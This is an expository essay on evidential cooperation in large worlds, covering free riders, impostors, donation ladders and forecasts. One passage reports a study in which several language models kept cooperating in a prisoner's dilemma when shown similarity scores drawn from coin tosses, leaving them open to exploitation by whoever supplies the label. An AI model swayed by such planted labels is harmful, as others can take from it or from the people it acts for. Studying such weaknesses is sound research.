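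A commenter on the same work regards this as a crux for how much ECL matters, and finds it unconvincing, though not totally implausible. The main objection is that intending to do something is different from making your future self do it. Suppose the suffering reducer commits today and later gets a chance to create the society that art lovers want. If she creates it, she has evidence that agents who decide as she does in such concrete situations will do something similar. But she will know why she is acting, and if her reason isn't simply the commitment, her act may not be evidence that she was ever truly committed, in which case it wouldn't be evidence about whether others were. The commenter finds the question confusing and isn't confident of this answer.

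The objection wouldn't apply to an agent who could bind herself completely, as with the self-hypnosis manual in Oesterheld's story about Omega. She would choose only whether to make the commitment, and her later acts would follow from it whether or not they were evidence of anything. An updateless agent wouldn't need to bind herself, because she follows the policy she would have chosen before learning what she now knows. But DiGiovanni, discussing updateless decision theory elsewhere, asks why an agent should expect her future self to follow such a policy when that self would rather not.

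People can influence their future selves in cruder ways, such as spending time in communities with different values. The commenter is wary of this because a person could irreversibly change her values because of an argument she might later reject. An idealised agent could arrange to change back if the argument turned out to be confused, but people can't. A more specific method also makes her situation more unusual, so art lovers elsewhere are less likely to be facing the same decision.

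An unreliable commitment can still be worth making. If everyone who makes it keeps it only one time in ten, the expected gains and losses both fall by nine-tenths, so committing is still worthwhile if it was before. An agent is at risk if she keeps her commitment more reliably than others keep theirs. Suppose suffering reducers always keep their commitments, but art lovers keep theirs only one time in ten. A favour worth 100 then brings an expected benefit of 10 for each art lover who commits. The suffering reducer would still gain by committing at a δₒ of 1/3, but she would lose at 0.05.

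## Free riders, self-made exceptions and impostors

A suffering reducer who keeps her commitment among art lovers who usually break theirs helps many agents who do nothing for her. Free riders are the extreme case, since they defect whatever correlated agents do. Oesterheld expects a great many of them, like the 99.99 per cent of agents in his example who don't correlate with us at all, but he considers it unimportant that cooperators will benefit them too. He is right only about favours where helping one agent doesn't leave less for the rest.

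### When free riders dilute the return

Suppose there are *N* agents. Of these, *n* are correlated with one another to degree δ and the rest are free riders. As before, a correlated agent who cooperates can expect δ(*n* − 1) additional cooperators. If each act of cooperation gives every agent *b*, however many agents there are, her return is δ(*n* − 1)*b*. This doesn't depend on *N*, so adding even a million free riders wouldn't reduce her return.

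If each act helps only one agent, chosen at random from the whole population, an additional cooperator has a 1/(*N* − 1) chance of choosing her. Let *s* be the share of the other agents who are correlated with her, which is (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Her expected return is then *s*δ*b*, and cooperating is better when

*s*δ*b* > *c*

Take δ = 0.6, *b* = 5 and *c* = 2. If cooperators help only correlated agents, each expects 3 in return for giving up 2. If they help everyone and only one agent in ten is correlated, each expects only 0.3 in return. Untargeted cooperation then loses on average, even though the free riders do nothing but accept help. In Oesterheld's example, *s* is 0.0001 and δ is 0.01, so a favour to one random agent would have to be worth a million times what the helper gives up.

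When a favour benefits everyone who holds certain values, free riders can also matter if most of them hold different values from the cooperator's. In Chi and Aldred's model of a million agents, the chooser's values gained about $30 if she cooperated and $21 if she defected. If nine-tenths of the agents with other values are free riders, their side's contribution falls from $29.70 to $2.97, so cooperating yields $3.60 while defecting still yields $21. If nine-tenths of the agents who share her values are free riders as well, cooperating yields $3.06 and defecting yields $3.00. Evenly spread free riders reduce what is at stake on both sides, but cooperating remains better until so few correlated agents are left that the chooser's own dollar determines which choice is better.

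### Whom a cooperator may leave out

Oesterheld thinks a cooperator can safely stop helping free riders, the agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. The cooperator's decision to exclude them is evidence that correlated agents will adopt the same rule, but she loses nothing, because the rule doesn't exclude her. In the example above, excluding free riders raises her expected return from 0.3 to 3.

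That assumes she can recognise free riders. Since δ*b* is 3 and *c* is 2, at least two-thirds of cooperators' help has to reach correlated agents for them to break even. Suppose 90 per cent of correlated agents and 10 per cent of free riders pass the test they use. If 100 of 1,000 agents are correlated and the rest are free riders, 90 of each will pass. Because free riders are so common, only half the help reaches correlated agents, and cooperating still loses, with a return of 1.5 against a *c* of 2. If only 1 per cent of free riders pass, the return is about 2.7, and cooperating gains.

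A cooperator might go further and exclude some of the other cooperators. Suppose agents come in two types, and each can give up 2 to provide either 5 to an agent of the other type or 1 to an agent of its own type. One agent decides to help only her own type, hoping that the other type will go on helping hers. But agents of the other type, reasoning as she does, will decide to help only their own. Her expected return falls from 3 to 0.6, which is less than the 2 she gives up. Oesterheld warns that if we even look for a rule that favours us over other cooperators, we have reason to think that they are looking for one too.

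Oesterheld does allow for differences of degree. In a two-player game, the weaker the correlation, the more valuable a favour must be to be worth doing. He leaves open whether this result carries over to larger groups, where a cooperator's return comes from whoever happens to help her rather than from the agent she helps. If it does, cooperators might prefer to help the agents most correlated with them, and so divide into clusters that mostly help their own members.

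### Cooperate unless your name is Dennis

If correlated agents all reach the same answer, one of them might try to choose an answer that benefits only itself. Oesterheld imagines a player named Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. If everyone followed this policy, Dennis would receive help from all the others and give none.

The other players have no reason to care about Dennis's name, but they share his wish to be the one exception. A player called Dana who reasons the same way will decide that everyone except Dana should cooperate. Dennis's policy is therefore evidence that the others are exempting themselves, and if the players are perfectly correlated, they will all defect. He would do no better by deciding to cooperate and then changing his mind at the last moment, since the others could do the same.

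Some exemptions are harmless, because a cooperator would be glad for everyone to have them. Suppose perfectly correlated players can each provide 5 by giving up 2, except on one occasion in ten, when they must give up 8. If they always cooperate, each gains an average of 5 − 2.6 = 2.4 compared with universal defection. If they cooperate only when they must give up 2, each gains an average of 4.5 − 1.8 = 2.7. Dennis can therefore excuse himself when he would have to give up 8. But if he excuses himself whenever he can think of something special about his situation, he should expect the others to do the same.

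The case is harder if Dennis defects for a reason only he has, such as a private superstition about the letter C. By Oesterheld's rule about reasons, his defection is then no evidence that players without the superstition will defect, so he may benefit from their cooperation without cooperating himself. But he can't adopt the superstition in order to get this benefit, because then his reason for defecting would be the ordinary wish to gain by exploiting the others, which they may share.

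Half-hearted cooperation fails for the same reason as Dennis's policy and the suffering reducer's empty gestures. If a cooperator spends 2 on a favour but does it so carelessly that it is worth 3 instead of 5, she should expect correlated agents to be equally careless. At a δ of 0.6, her expected return is 1.8, less than the 2 she spent, so she would have done better to defect. This assumes that her carelessness predicts theirs as well as her cooperation predicts their cooperation. If she is careless only because she is tired, her carelessness may be very weak evidence of theirs.

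Oesterheld considers it a waste of time to worry about how others might cheat, because correlated agents will waste time on it too. That seems right when everyone benefits from a favour and free riders don't dilute it. When each favour goes to a single recipient, some checking for free riders is worthwhile. In the earlier example, cooperators who could identify free riders perfectly would each gain 3 − 2 = 1, so they could use up to 1 per favour on checking without a net loss.

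### Trying to do the opposite

A cleverer cheat might try to change how she makes decisions so that she always does the opposite of the others. If her choice were negatively correlated with theirs, her defecting would be evidence that they were cooperating.

One difficulty is that she would have to find out what the others were going to do. Another is that an agent who does the opposite of the others has to cooperate when they defect. If she will defect whatever they do, her choice isn't correlated with anyone's, and the change achieves nothing. Oesterheld compares this to committing to write down the hundredth digit of π and then writing 6, in the hope of making that digit a 6. Once she has handed the decision to a new procedure, she can't also choose its output.

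If her choice wasn't already correlated with the others', she also had no need to change herself, because she could have defected anyway. If it was positively correlated, her decision to change herself is evidence that the others are changing themselves in the same way. The plan is impossible for two exact copies, because it requires them to do opposite things and they always do the same thing.

Some agents might be negatively correlated with others without planning to be. Oesterheld thinks there may be a few eccentrics who reason about cooperation much as we do and then invert the answer, but he doubts evolution would produce many. The amount of negative correlation in a group is also limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

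Oesterheld's lower bound on the average covariance in a group of *n* agents is −1/(4(*n* − 1)). If all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, the corresponding lower bound on the average δ is −1/(*n* − 1), so an average agent's cooperation can be evidence of at most one fewer cooperator among the others. A group reaches this limit if the number of cooperators is fixed in advance, as when twenty people draw from a hat containing six letter Cs and fourteen letter Ds. Anyone who draws a C leaves five Cs for the other nineteen, and anyone who draws a D leaves six. By contrast, if all twenty are perfectly correlated, one person's cooperation is evidence of nineteen more cooperators.

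A cooperator in a large group therefore has little to fear from negative correlation, unless she has some reason to think she is far from average. The greater risk is that she mistakes zero correlation for positive correlation.

### Agents that only appear similar

Dennis can't profit from his exemption because he really does reason like the others, whereas an impostor only appears to. Impostors can't exploit Howard's self-recognising program, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this method requires full access to the other program's code and very careful coordination on which program to use.

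Much less information can be enough. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, consider two people who each choose a policy to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Before it moves, each policy receives a single number that measures, with some random error, how different the two policies are. A threshold policy cooperates if this number is at or below its threshold and defects otherwise.

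In the simplest example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each policy. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25. The policy with the lower threshold then cooperates only if its error is at most 0.25, which has probability 1/4. The other cooperates only if its error is at most 0.5, which has probability 1/2.

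If both thresholds are 1, both policies are certain to cooperate. Suppose one player then lowers hers to 0.9, hoping to defect a little more often. The gap is now 0.1, so the other policy cooperates with probability 0.9. Her own cooperates with probability only 0.8, because its threshold has fallen and the number it receives has risen. She saves 0.2*c* and loses 0.1*b*, so undercutting the other player doesn't pay if

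*b* ≥ 2*c*

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, she saves 0.4 and loses 0.5, so she should keep her threshold where it is. If *b* were 3, she would lose only 0.3, and cooperation would unravel. When *b* is at least 2*c*, any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1 is stable, though the players cooperate less often at lower ones. Two policies that always defect are also stable, but two that cooperate with everyone are not, because either player could switch to defecting without losing the other's cooperation.

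The distribution of the errors matters more than their size. If all the errors were ten times as large, the players could use thresholds ten times as high and cooperate just as often. But if the errors have no upper limit, full cooperation is never stable. With normally distributed errors and *b* equal to 2*c*, the players can cooperate at most half the time.

A causal decision theorist can accept this whole argument, because a player who chooses a less cooperative policy causes the other policy to receive a higher number. Distant agents in a large world receive no such number, so an impostor can't deceive them with a false one, but they also can't detect a defector and withhold their help.

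Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a result that rules out some exceptions of the kind Dennis wanted. In symmetric games like this one, under some natural conditions on how the difference between policies is measured, whenever a stable outcome gives one player more than the other, some other stable outcome is better for at least one player and worse for neither. Part of the reason is that the player who gets less can often do better by copying the other's policy. One of the conditions is that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does.

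Protection is weaker if players can fake the number. Suppose a player who always defects can make her policy look identical to the other player's with probability *f*. Compared with full mutual cooperation, she saves *c* and loses at most (1 − *f*)*b*, which is her loss if her policy always looks different when the fake fails. Cooperation can therefore be stable only if (1 − *f*)*b* is at least *c*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, it cannot be stable if the fake succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time.

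Even without fakes, players may not find the cooperative outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex dilemma, in which each network scored −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. The networks took turns learning the best response they could find to each other. When they started from random settings, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well both against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 pairs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

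### Similarity as a label

In that model, the number depends on the policies, but an agent who is only told that another is similar has to decide whether to believe it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. One defected at every score.

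To describe this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium, in which a player considering a change expects the other to make the same change with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise not to change. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when the score is above one half. This matches the condition δ*b* > *c* when *b* is twice *c*, provided the score is a good estimate of δ.

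The models were poor at judging whether a similarity score was relevant to how the other player would act. In another test, the researchers told five models how they had supposedly obtained the score, in some cases by comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which have nothing to do with how anyone plays. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when these scores were high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised the scores as noise, but at a score of 100 per cent DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Kundu and colleagues warn that such a score may be only a "persuasive label". They also cite evidence that people are more helpful towards strangers who share their birthday.

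Anyone who can supply the label can exploit an agent that responds to labels in this way, collecting *b* from it and giving nothing back. Letting the agent judge similarity itself may not help much. When the models read one another's answers and reasoning, they gave high similarity scores even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. An impostor might therefore succeed just by explaining itself in a familiar way.

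### When cooperators meet cooperators

Evolution can favour cooperators even if individuals don't judge how similar they are to one another, as long as cooperators tend to meet other cooperators. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* models individuals who are "hardwired" to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and assumes that the type with the higher expected payoff reproduces faster.

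Let *p* be the probability that a cooperator's opponent is a cooperator, and *q* the probability that a defector's opponent is one. Cooperators average *pb* − *c* and defectors average *qb*. Cooperators therefore spread when

(*p* − *q*)*b* > *c*

The difference *p* − *q*, called the index of assortativity, takes the place of δ. For relatives, this condition corresponds to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule that altruism can spread when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. Suppose each child copies the type of one parent, chosen at random, and the parents' types are independent. Two siblings have a 1/2 chance of copying the same parent, and if they do, their types always match. If they copy different parents, their types are independent. The index is therefore 1/2, and cooperation between siblings spreads if *b* is more than twice *c*.

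The formula has the same form as the evidential one, but its index measures how often each type actually meets cooperators, whereas δ measures what a player would infer from her own choice, which a hardwired cooperator doesn't do. Causal decision theorists can agree that cooperators will spread in such a population and still say that an individual with a choice should defect, because her choice wouldn't change whom she is paired with.

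Assortment also helps explain how cooperation could begin. If individuals meet at random, a rare cooperator almost always meets defectors. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982), in *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, argue that meetings in nature are rarely random, because family, social structure and custom influence who meets whom. Suppose half of all meetings are between individuals of the same type and the rest are random. If only 1 per cent of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator 50.5 per cent of the time, and a defector meets one 0.5 per cent of the time. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, cooperators average about 0.53 and defectors about 0.03.

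When individuals choose their partners by appearance, mimicry becomes a threat. Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation*, discusses voluntary matching where signals of a player's type are informative but imperfect. A simple version has a population divided equally between cooperators and defectors, in which 90 per cent of cooperators look trustworthy and everyone pairs off at random with someone of similar appearance. The index then depends on how many defectors also look trustworthy:

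| Defectors who look trustworthy | Cooperators' chance of meeting a cooperator | Defectors' chance of meeting a cooperator | Index of assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, the index has to exceed 0.4, so cooperators do worse than defectors once 30 per cent of defectors look trustworthy. Even a fairly reliable signal is little use when cooperators are rare. If 1 per cent of the population cooperates and only 10 per cent of defectors are mimics, most individuals who look trustworthy are still defectors. The index is then about 0.07, so *b* would have to be about 15 times *c* for cooperators to do better. Such a signal could help maintain cooperation that is already common, but it is much less likely to get cooperation started.

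Mimicry is easiest when the signal is unrelated to an individual's behavior. Biologists have studied simulated populations whose members carry arbitrary tags and can cooperate only with others who share their tag. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, cooperation can persist in these populations but is never stable. A tag whose carriers happen to cooperate becomes common. Defectors with the same tag then take over, while a new cooperative tag may appear elsewhere.

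Hamilton and Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that would avoid this problem. It would give its carriers a green beard and make them help anyone else who had one, and nobody without the gene could grow the beard. The last condition keeps out impostors, but a mutation that kept the beard and removed the helping behavior would let them in. Biologists have suggested possible examples in red fire ants, a social amoeba and yeast, but they disagree about how widely the effect occurs in nature.

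## Helping players who can never repay

In the populations just described, a cooperator does well when the individual it helps also helps it. Evidential cooperation doesn't require this. If a player's choice is evidence about several other players' choices, she may get help from one of them while helping another who can do nothing for her.

### The donation circle

Oesterheld illustrates this with six players in a circle. Each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2. They choose once, without communicating, and know that they decide in similar ways. Each gets $5 if all six give, but only $2 if all six keep. No player can repay her predecessor, the only one who can help her.

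Causal decision theorists will defect here, as in any one-shot dilemma. By the evidential calculation, a player should cooperate if δ, which now measures the dependence between her choice and her predecessor's, is more than 2/5. This holds even if her successor can never repay her, though she can still safely refuse to help a known free rider. She can still suffer one-off exploitation, but by a different player from the one who received her $5.

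If the game repeats, the players could protect themselves with tit for tat, each copying what her predecessor did in the previous round, but a defector is punished only if every other player passes the defection on. Suppose one player in a circle of six defects in round 1 to keep an extra $2. Her successor defects in round 2, the next player defects in round 3, and so on, until her predecessor defects in round 6 and she misses out on $5. If each of the other five players passes the defection on 80 per cent of the time, the punishment reaches her about 33 per cent of the time and costs her an average of $1.64, so she gains by defecting. In a circle of twenty, the average punishment is only about 68 cents even if each player passes the defection on 90 per cent of the time.

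Oesterheld contrasts this with evidential cooperation, which depends only on the correlation between pairs of players and so doesn't weaken as the circle grows. That is true as long as every player has a reason to cooperate. But a player without one can also take away the others' reasons, as a variation on an example from Chi and Aldred shows. Their three agents have different amounts at stake:

| Agent | Can keep | Or can give | Receives if all give | Should give if δ exceeds |
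|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $4 to B | $7 from C | 0.14 |
| B | $1 | $5 to C | $4 from A | 0.25 |
| C | $2 | $7 to A | $5 from B | 0.40 |

A gives by clapping her hands, B by whirring an antenna and C by stamping a wheel. Chi and Aldred suggest that very similar reasoners would ignore these differences and see themselves as making the same choice, between keeping money and giving it. They conclude that A should give, because C will then probably give too.

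Now suppose that δ is 0.3 for every pair, and that all three know this. C should keep her $2, since she can expect only $1.50 in return for giving it up. A can work this out and has no other possible benefactor, so she keeps her $1. B, who depends on A, then does the same. A and B had strong enough correlations to justify giving, but neither gives because C won't. So one player's refusal can also stop a whole circle of evidential cooperators from giving, if the others know about it.

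### The donation ladder

In Oesterheld's donation ladder, the players are in a line but don't know their positions, and each can give $5 to the next player down or keep $2. Nobody can give to the first player, and a gift from the last player reaches nobody. Tit for tat would be useless even if the game were repeated, because nothing a player does can affect those above her.

With 100 players, each has a 99 per cent chance of having a predecessor. If their choices are perfectly correlated, cooperating is worth 0.99 × $5 = $4.95 and defecting is worth $2. With a weaker correlation, a player should cooperate if

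0.99 × δ × 5 > 2

so δ has to exceed about 0.404, barely more than in the circle.

When everyone cooperates, 99 players get $5 each and the first player gets nothing. She would have had $2 if everyone had defected, so she is the only one who ends up worse off. The last player's sacrifice is wasted, but she still receives $5. Nobody defected against the first player, so she hasn't suffered one-off exploitation in the usual sense. Her policy was a good bet given what she knew, but she was unlucky.

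Oesterheld compares the ladder to one person's life. A person can help her future selves, but they can never repay her. If she cares only about her present experiences, she might still look after her future selves, because this is evidence that her past selves looked after her. The comparison is imperfect because people often remember how their past selves behaved, but players on the ladder know nothing about their predecessors' choices.

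A player can also divide a favour among several others. In another version, each player can keep $5 or give $2 to each of three later players. None of the three gains as much as the giver loses, but in a long list where everyone cooperates, players receive almost $6 on average. Since that is only slightly more than $5, cooperating pays only if δ is more than about 5/6.

### When players know their positions

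Suppose the players learn their positions before they choose. No. 1 now knows that nobody can help her. Giving up $2 can't be evidence that she will receive anything, so she defects.

No. 2 can predict this. His only possible benefactor will defect whatever he does, so his δ is zero and he defects too. No. 3 can predict that No. 2 will defect, so he also defects, and so on down the line. No. 42 defects although his situation is almost identical to No. 41's, and everyone ends up with $2. The same kind of argument undermines cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, although there it starts from the end. Oesterheld notes that many people find the conclusion unsatisfactory in that case too.

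One reply is that the players should follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their positions. At that point, each would have expected $4.95 if everyone cooperated and $2 if everyone defected, so all of them would have committed to cooperating if they could. Updateless players would cooperate even without a commitment.

This reply is convincing for players who made the commitment. It is less convincing for No. 1 if she made none, since she would have to give up $2 knowing she will get nothing back. Oesterheld concedes that, without commitment or updatelessness, No. 1 still wins by defecting.

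But the reply holds even if some players don't accept it. Suppose ten of the 100 players, scattered at random, will defect, and the other 90 are updateless and perfectly correlated. Before learning her position, each of the 90 has an 89 per cent chance of following another of them, so the policy of cooperating is worth $4.45. Each defector costs the next player $5, but the loss stops there, because the unravelling spreads only if players treat the defection above them as a reason to defect, and updateless players don't.

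Oesterheld also gives a reason for players far down the line to cooperate even if they are not updateless. No. 42 defects only because he thinks about what the 41 players above him will do. If he ignores that and reasons only that No. 41 is in nearly the same position, he has evidence that No. 41 is reasoning this way too, and both cooperate. No. 1 can't ignore the fact that she has no predecessor, and No. 2 may not be able to either, but Oesterheld thinks players with two-digit numbers might.

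This is less convincing, because one player must be the first to ignore the chain. Her predecessor doesn't ignore it, so he defects and she gets nothing. If she knew she was the first, she would defect too, and the unravelling would start again from her.

The reply can work if nobody knows where that point is. Suppose No. 42 knows his own number but thinks the first player to ignore the chain is equally likely to be any of the 40 from No. 3 to No. 42, and that everyone after that player will choose as he does. No. 42 then has only a 1 in 40 chance of being the first, so cooperating is worth about $4.88 to him.

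He also has to avoid working out what the players above him will do, and it is hard to see how he could decide to avoid this unless he already suspected the conclusion. If he has followed the argument to its end, he needs some reason to think that No. 41 hasn't, or can set it aside. The reply may explain how people who don't think far ahead could keep cooperating, but it gives a careful reasoner little reason to cooperate.

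### Strong and weak civilisations

Oesterheld applies the ladder to a universe of civilisations that developed at different times and now differ greatly in power. Most of them hide, so none knows whether it is the strongest. One civilisation meets another that has very weak defences and still suffers from diseases the first could cure instantly. Advisers to the stronger civilisation's leader recommend destroying the weaker one and using its resources. The weaker civilisation can neither resist nor repay any help it receives.

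Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to reject this advice if her decision is correlated strongly enough with those of other civilisations. Her own civilisation might one day be at the mercy of a stronger one, and by sparing the weak she gains evidence that the strong will spare her. Let *h* be the probability that she will ever be in that position, *b* the value of her civilisation's survival, and *c* the value of the resources she could take. She should spare the weaker civilisation if

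*h*δ*b* > *c*

If survival is worth 1,000 times as much as the resources, *h* is 5 per cent and δ is 0.1, she gives up 1 and can expect 5 in return.

But her ignorance may not last. Suppose there are 100 civilisations and she meets the others in random order. At first, the chance that hers is the strongest is 1 per cent. After she has met one weaker civilisation, it is 2 per cent. If she has met 49 and all were weaker, it is 50 per cent, and *h* should be correspondingly lower. Each weaker civilisation she meets gives her less reason to be merciful, even though the civilisations she meets are just as vulnerable.

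δ may also be lower than it first appears. Any civilisation strong enough to destroy hers has probably met many weaker ones, so it may be fairly sure that it has nobody to fear. Because she is uncertain of her own rank, her decision is weaker evidence about what such a confident civilisation will do. If the strongest civilisation knows its rank, it is in the same position as No. 1 on the ladder, and the second strongest can predict what it will do.

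Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might hide partly to keep one another ignorant of their ranks. If they all advertised their power, the strongest would learn that it was dominant and would have no evidential reason to be friendly, unless it was updateless or had already committed to being friendly. But a hidden civilisation can still learn about its rank from the others it finds. The strongest civilisation therefore has the most reason to be merciful if it has met few others or decided how to treat weaker ones before it met any.

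### Influence in one direction

Agents can also be unable to repay a favour because of what they value or know. Oesterheld describes Luca, who cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation can't produce it. He thinks that some other universes are entirely computable, so nothing that happens in them matters to him. But he expects their inhabitants to reason about cooperation much as he does, and he has found ways to promote their values in his own universe that take few resources.

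They can do nothing for Luca, but Oesterheld argues that Luca should still help them, because this makes it more likely that other agents will help him, including some whom he can't help. Agents may also lack the knowledge to repay a favour, for example if nothing in their universe suggests that others exist. Luca does need to think it likely enough that someone who reasons as he does can help him. If he were sure that no such agent existed, he would be in No. 1's position.

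In these cases, help can go in only one direction between two agents. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers a case where evidence also goes in only one direction. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. The paper concludes that if Alice can help only one of the others, she should help Charlie, although helping Bob seems natural because he is the one she influences in this evidential sense.

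The answer comes from one of Chi and Aldred's examples, presumably the one with A, B and C, and their method of looking for equivalent choices explains it. Alice wants Bob to help her, so she looks for the equivalent choice of her own. Her choice is evidence about Bob's, just as Charlie's is evidence about hers, so Bob helping Alice corresponds to Alice helping Charlie. If she helps Charlie, she therefore has evidence that Bob will help her. If she helps Bob, she is helping the agent her choice is evidence about, and the corresponding choice for Bob is to help Charlie.

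Suppose a favour costs $2 and is worth $5, and δ is 0.6 in each direction where there is dependence. Alice expects $3 from Bob if she helps Charlie and nothing if she helps Bob, so she should help Charlie. Bob should help Alice because this is evidence that Charlie will help him, and Charlie should help Bob because this is evidence that Alice will help Charlie.

Alice and Bob couldn't make such an arrangement without Charlie. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* considers two agents who can adjust the size of their favours. Both can expect to gain only if the product of four numbers exceeds 1: each agent's influence on the other, and the benefit each can provide per unit it gives up. If Bob has no influence on Alice, the product is zero. However much Alice offers him, helping her is no evidence that he will receive it, so he has no evidential reason to help.

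The same calculation works for the triangle. Suppose the three influences are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.036. If each dollar spent on a favour is worth $4 to the recipient, multiplying by 4³ gives about 2.3, and the three can find favours of different sizes that benefit them all. If each dollar is worth only $2.50, the result is about 0.56 and no such set of favours exists. More valuable favours can therefore make up for a weak influence, but not for an influence of zero, which makes the whole product zero.

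If two agents have the same beliefs and neither knows what either will choose, Alice's choice can be evidence about Bob's only if his is also evidence about hers, though the two values of δ may differ. The evidence can go in only one direction if Bob already knows what Alice will do, because his own choice then gives him no further evidence about hers. But such knowledge alone could hardly produce the whole triangle, since Bob would have to know Alice's choice before making his own, Charlie would have to know Bob's, and Alice would have to know Charlie's. No order of choosing allows this unless they can predict one another, so a complete triangle is more likely to arise when the three disagree about how similar they are.

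## A player who learns what the others will do

Knowing what others will choose can also ruin cooperation that would have benefited everyone. Oesterheld illustrates this with a story about the donation game, in which each of twenty players can take $5 or give $2 to every other player. One player has accepted the argument for cooperating, so she writes a C on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker reads it and says that he and his colleagues have handled these games for years. At first they only bet on the answers, but later they began telling each player what the others would choose. This changed how people played, so the postal workers adjusted their methods and are now almost never wrong. He tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect and one will cooperate, then hands back her card with a pen so she can change her answer.

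If she believes him, she expects $2 if she leaves the card alone and $7 if she changes the C to a D.

### How a forecast removes the dependence

She gives up $5 by cooperating, and each additional cooperator is worth $2 to her. Her choice therefore has to be evidence of more than 2.5 additional cooperators. Let *N* be the number of other players who cooperate and *F* the postal worker's forecast. By the evidential calculation, she should cooperate only if

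E(*N* | she cooperates, *F*) − E(*N* | she defects, *F*) > 2.5

where E stands for the expected number. Oesterheld's explanation is that a reliable forecast makes the two expectations almost equal. Her choice would normally be evidence of how similar people decide, but the forecast has already told her what they will do.

A simple example shows how reliable the forecast has to be. Suppose each of the others independently matches her choice 80 per cent of the time. Before she hears a forecast, each has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating if she cooperates and a 20 per cent chance if she defects, so the difference, δ, is 0.6. Suppose also that the postal workers forecast each player separately and are equally accurate whatever anyone chooses. If they are right 99 per cent of the time and predict that a certain player will defect, Bayes's rule gives him a 3.9 per cent chance of cooperating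 if she cooperates and a 0.3 per cent chance if she defects, which reduces δ to about 0.036.

| Accuracy of the forecasts | δ | Additional cooperators if she cooperates | Their value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 0.60 | 11.4 | $22.80 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 5.3 | $10.67 |
| 99% | 0.036 | 0.69 | $1.38 |
| 99.9% | 0.0037 | 0.07 | $0.14 |

She should still cooperate if the forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time, but should defect once their accuracy passes about 96 per cent. She would also still have a reason to cooperate if the forecast covered only some of the players. Even if it were always right about 14 of them, the correlation between her choice and those of the other five would be worth $6 to her.

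In this example, a forecast of cooperation reduces δ by the same amount as a forecast of defection. If the postal worker had told her that all 19 others would cooperate, she would expect $38 from cooperating and $43 from defecting, so she would still change her card.

### Why everyone does worse

Each of the other players has been in the same position and reasoned in the same way. If players defect whenever they hear a reliable forecast, a forecast of defection will come true and a forecast of general cooperation will be wrong. In Oesterheld's story, the 19 defectors get $7 each and the lone cooperator gets nothing. If they had heard no forecast and their choices were perfectly correlated, they would all have cooperated and got $38 each.

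If only one player heard the forecast, she could take an extra $5 while the others went on cooperating, but telling everyone does harm. Oesterheld, adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's, says that lack of knowledge is "evidential power".

Evidential reasoners who expected this would pay to remain ignorant. Twenty perfectly correlated players would each pay up to $33 to keep the postal worker quiet. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a similar choice in Newcomb's problem. The experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the chooser pays them $1, and the predictor has also foreseen whether she will pay. An agent who follows EDT knows that if she saw the contents, she would take both boxes whatever they were, and that the predictor would then have left the opaque box empty. She therefore pays the dollar to avoid seeing inside.

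### Updatelessness and its cost

An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because she does what she would have committed to doing before she received it. Oesterheld explains this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, the perfect predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would pay the $100 after tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money.

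If an agent commits, before learning how the coin landed, to pay $100 on tails, she gains 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. Once she knows it landed tails, she does better by keeping her $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. An updateless agent still learns from experience. In Oesterheld's example, she throws away an apple that tastes foul, because she would have decided in advance to throw away foul apples.

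The same policy works at the post office. If a player commits to cooperating whatever the postal worker says, she has evidence that correlated players have done the same, so she can expect better news when she gets there. Oesterheld also says that someone who had always reasoned correctly about such problems would cooperate without having made this particular commitment. He mentions other defences of updatelessness that don't rely on commitment, but considers them more complicated and less well established.

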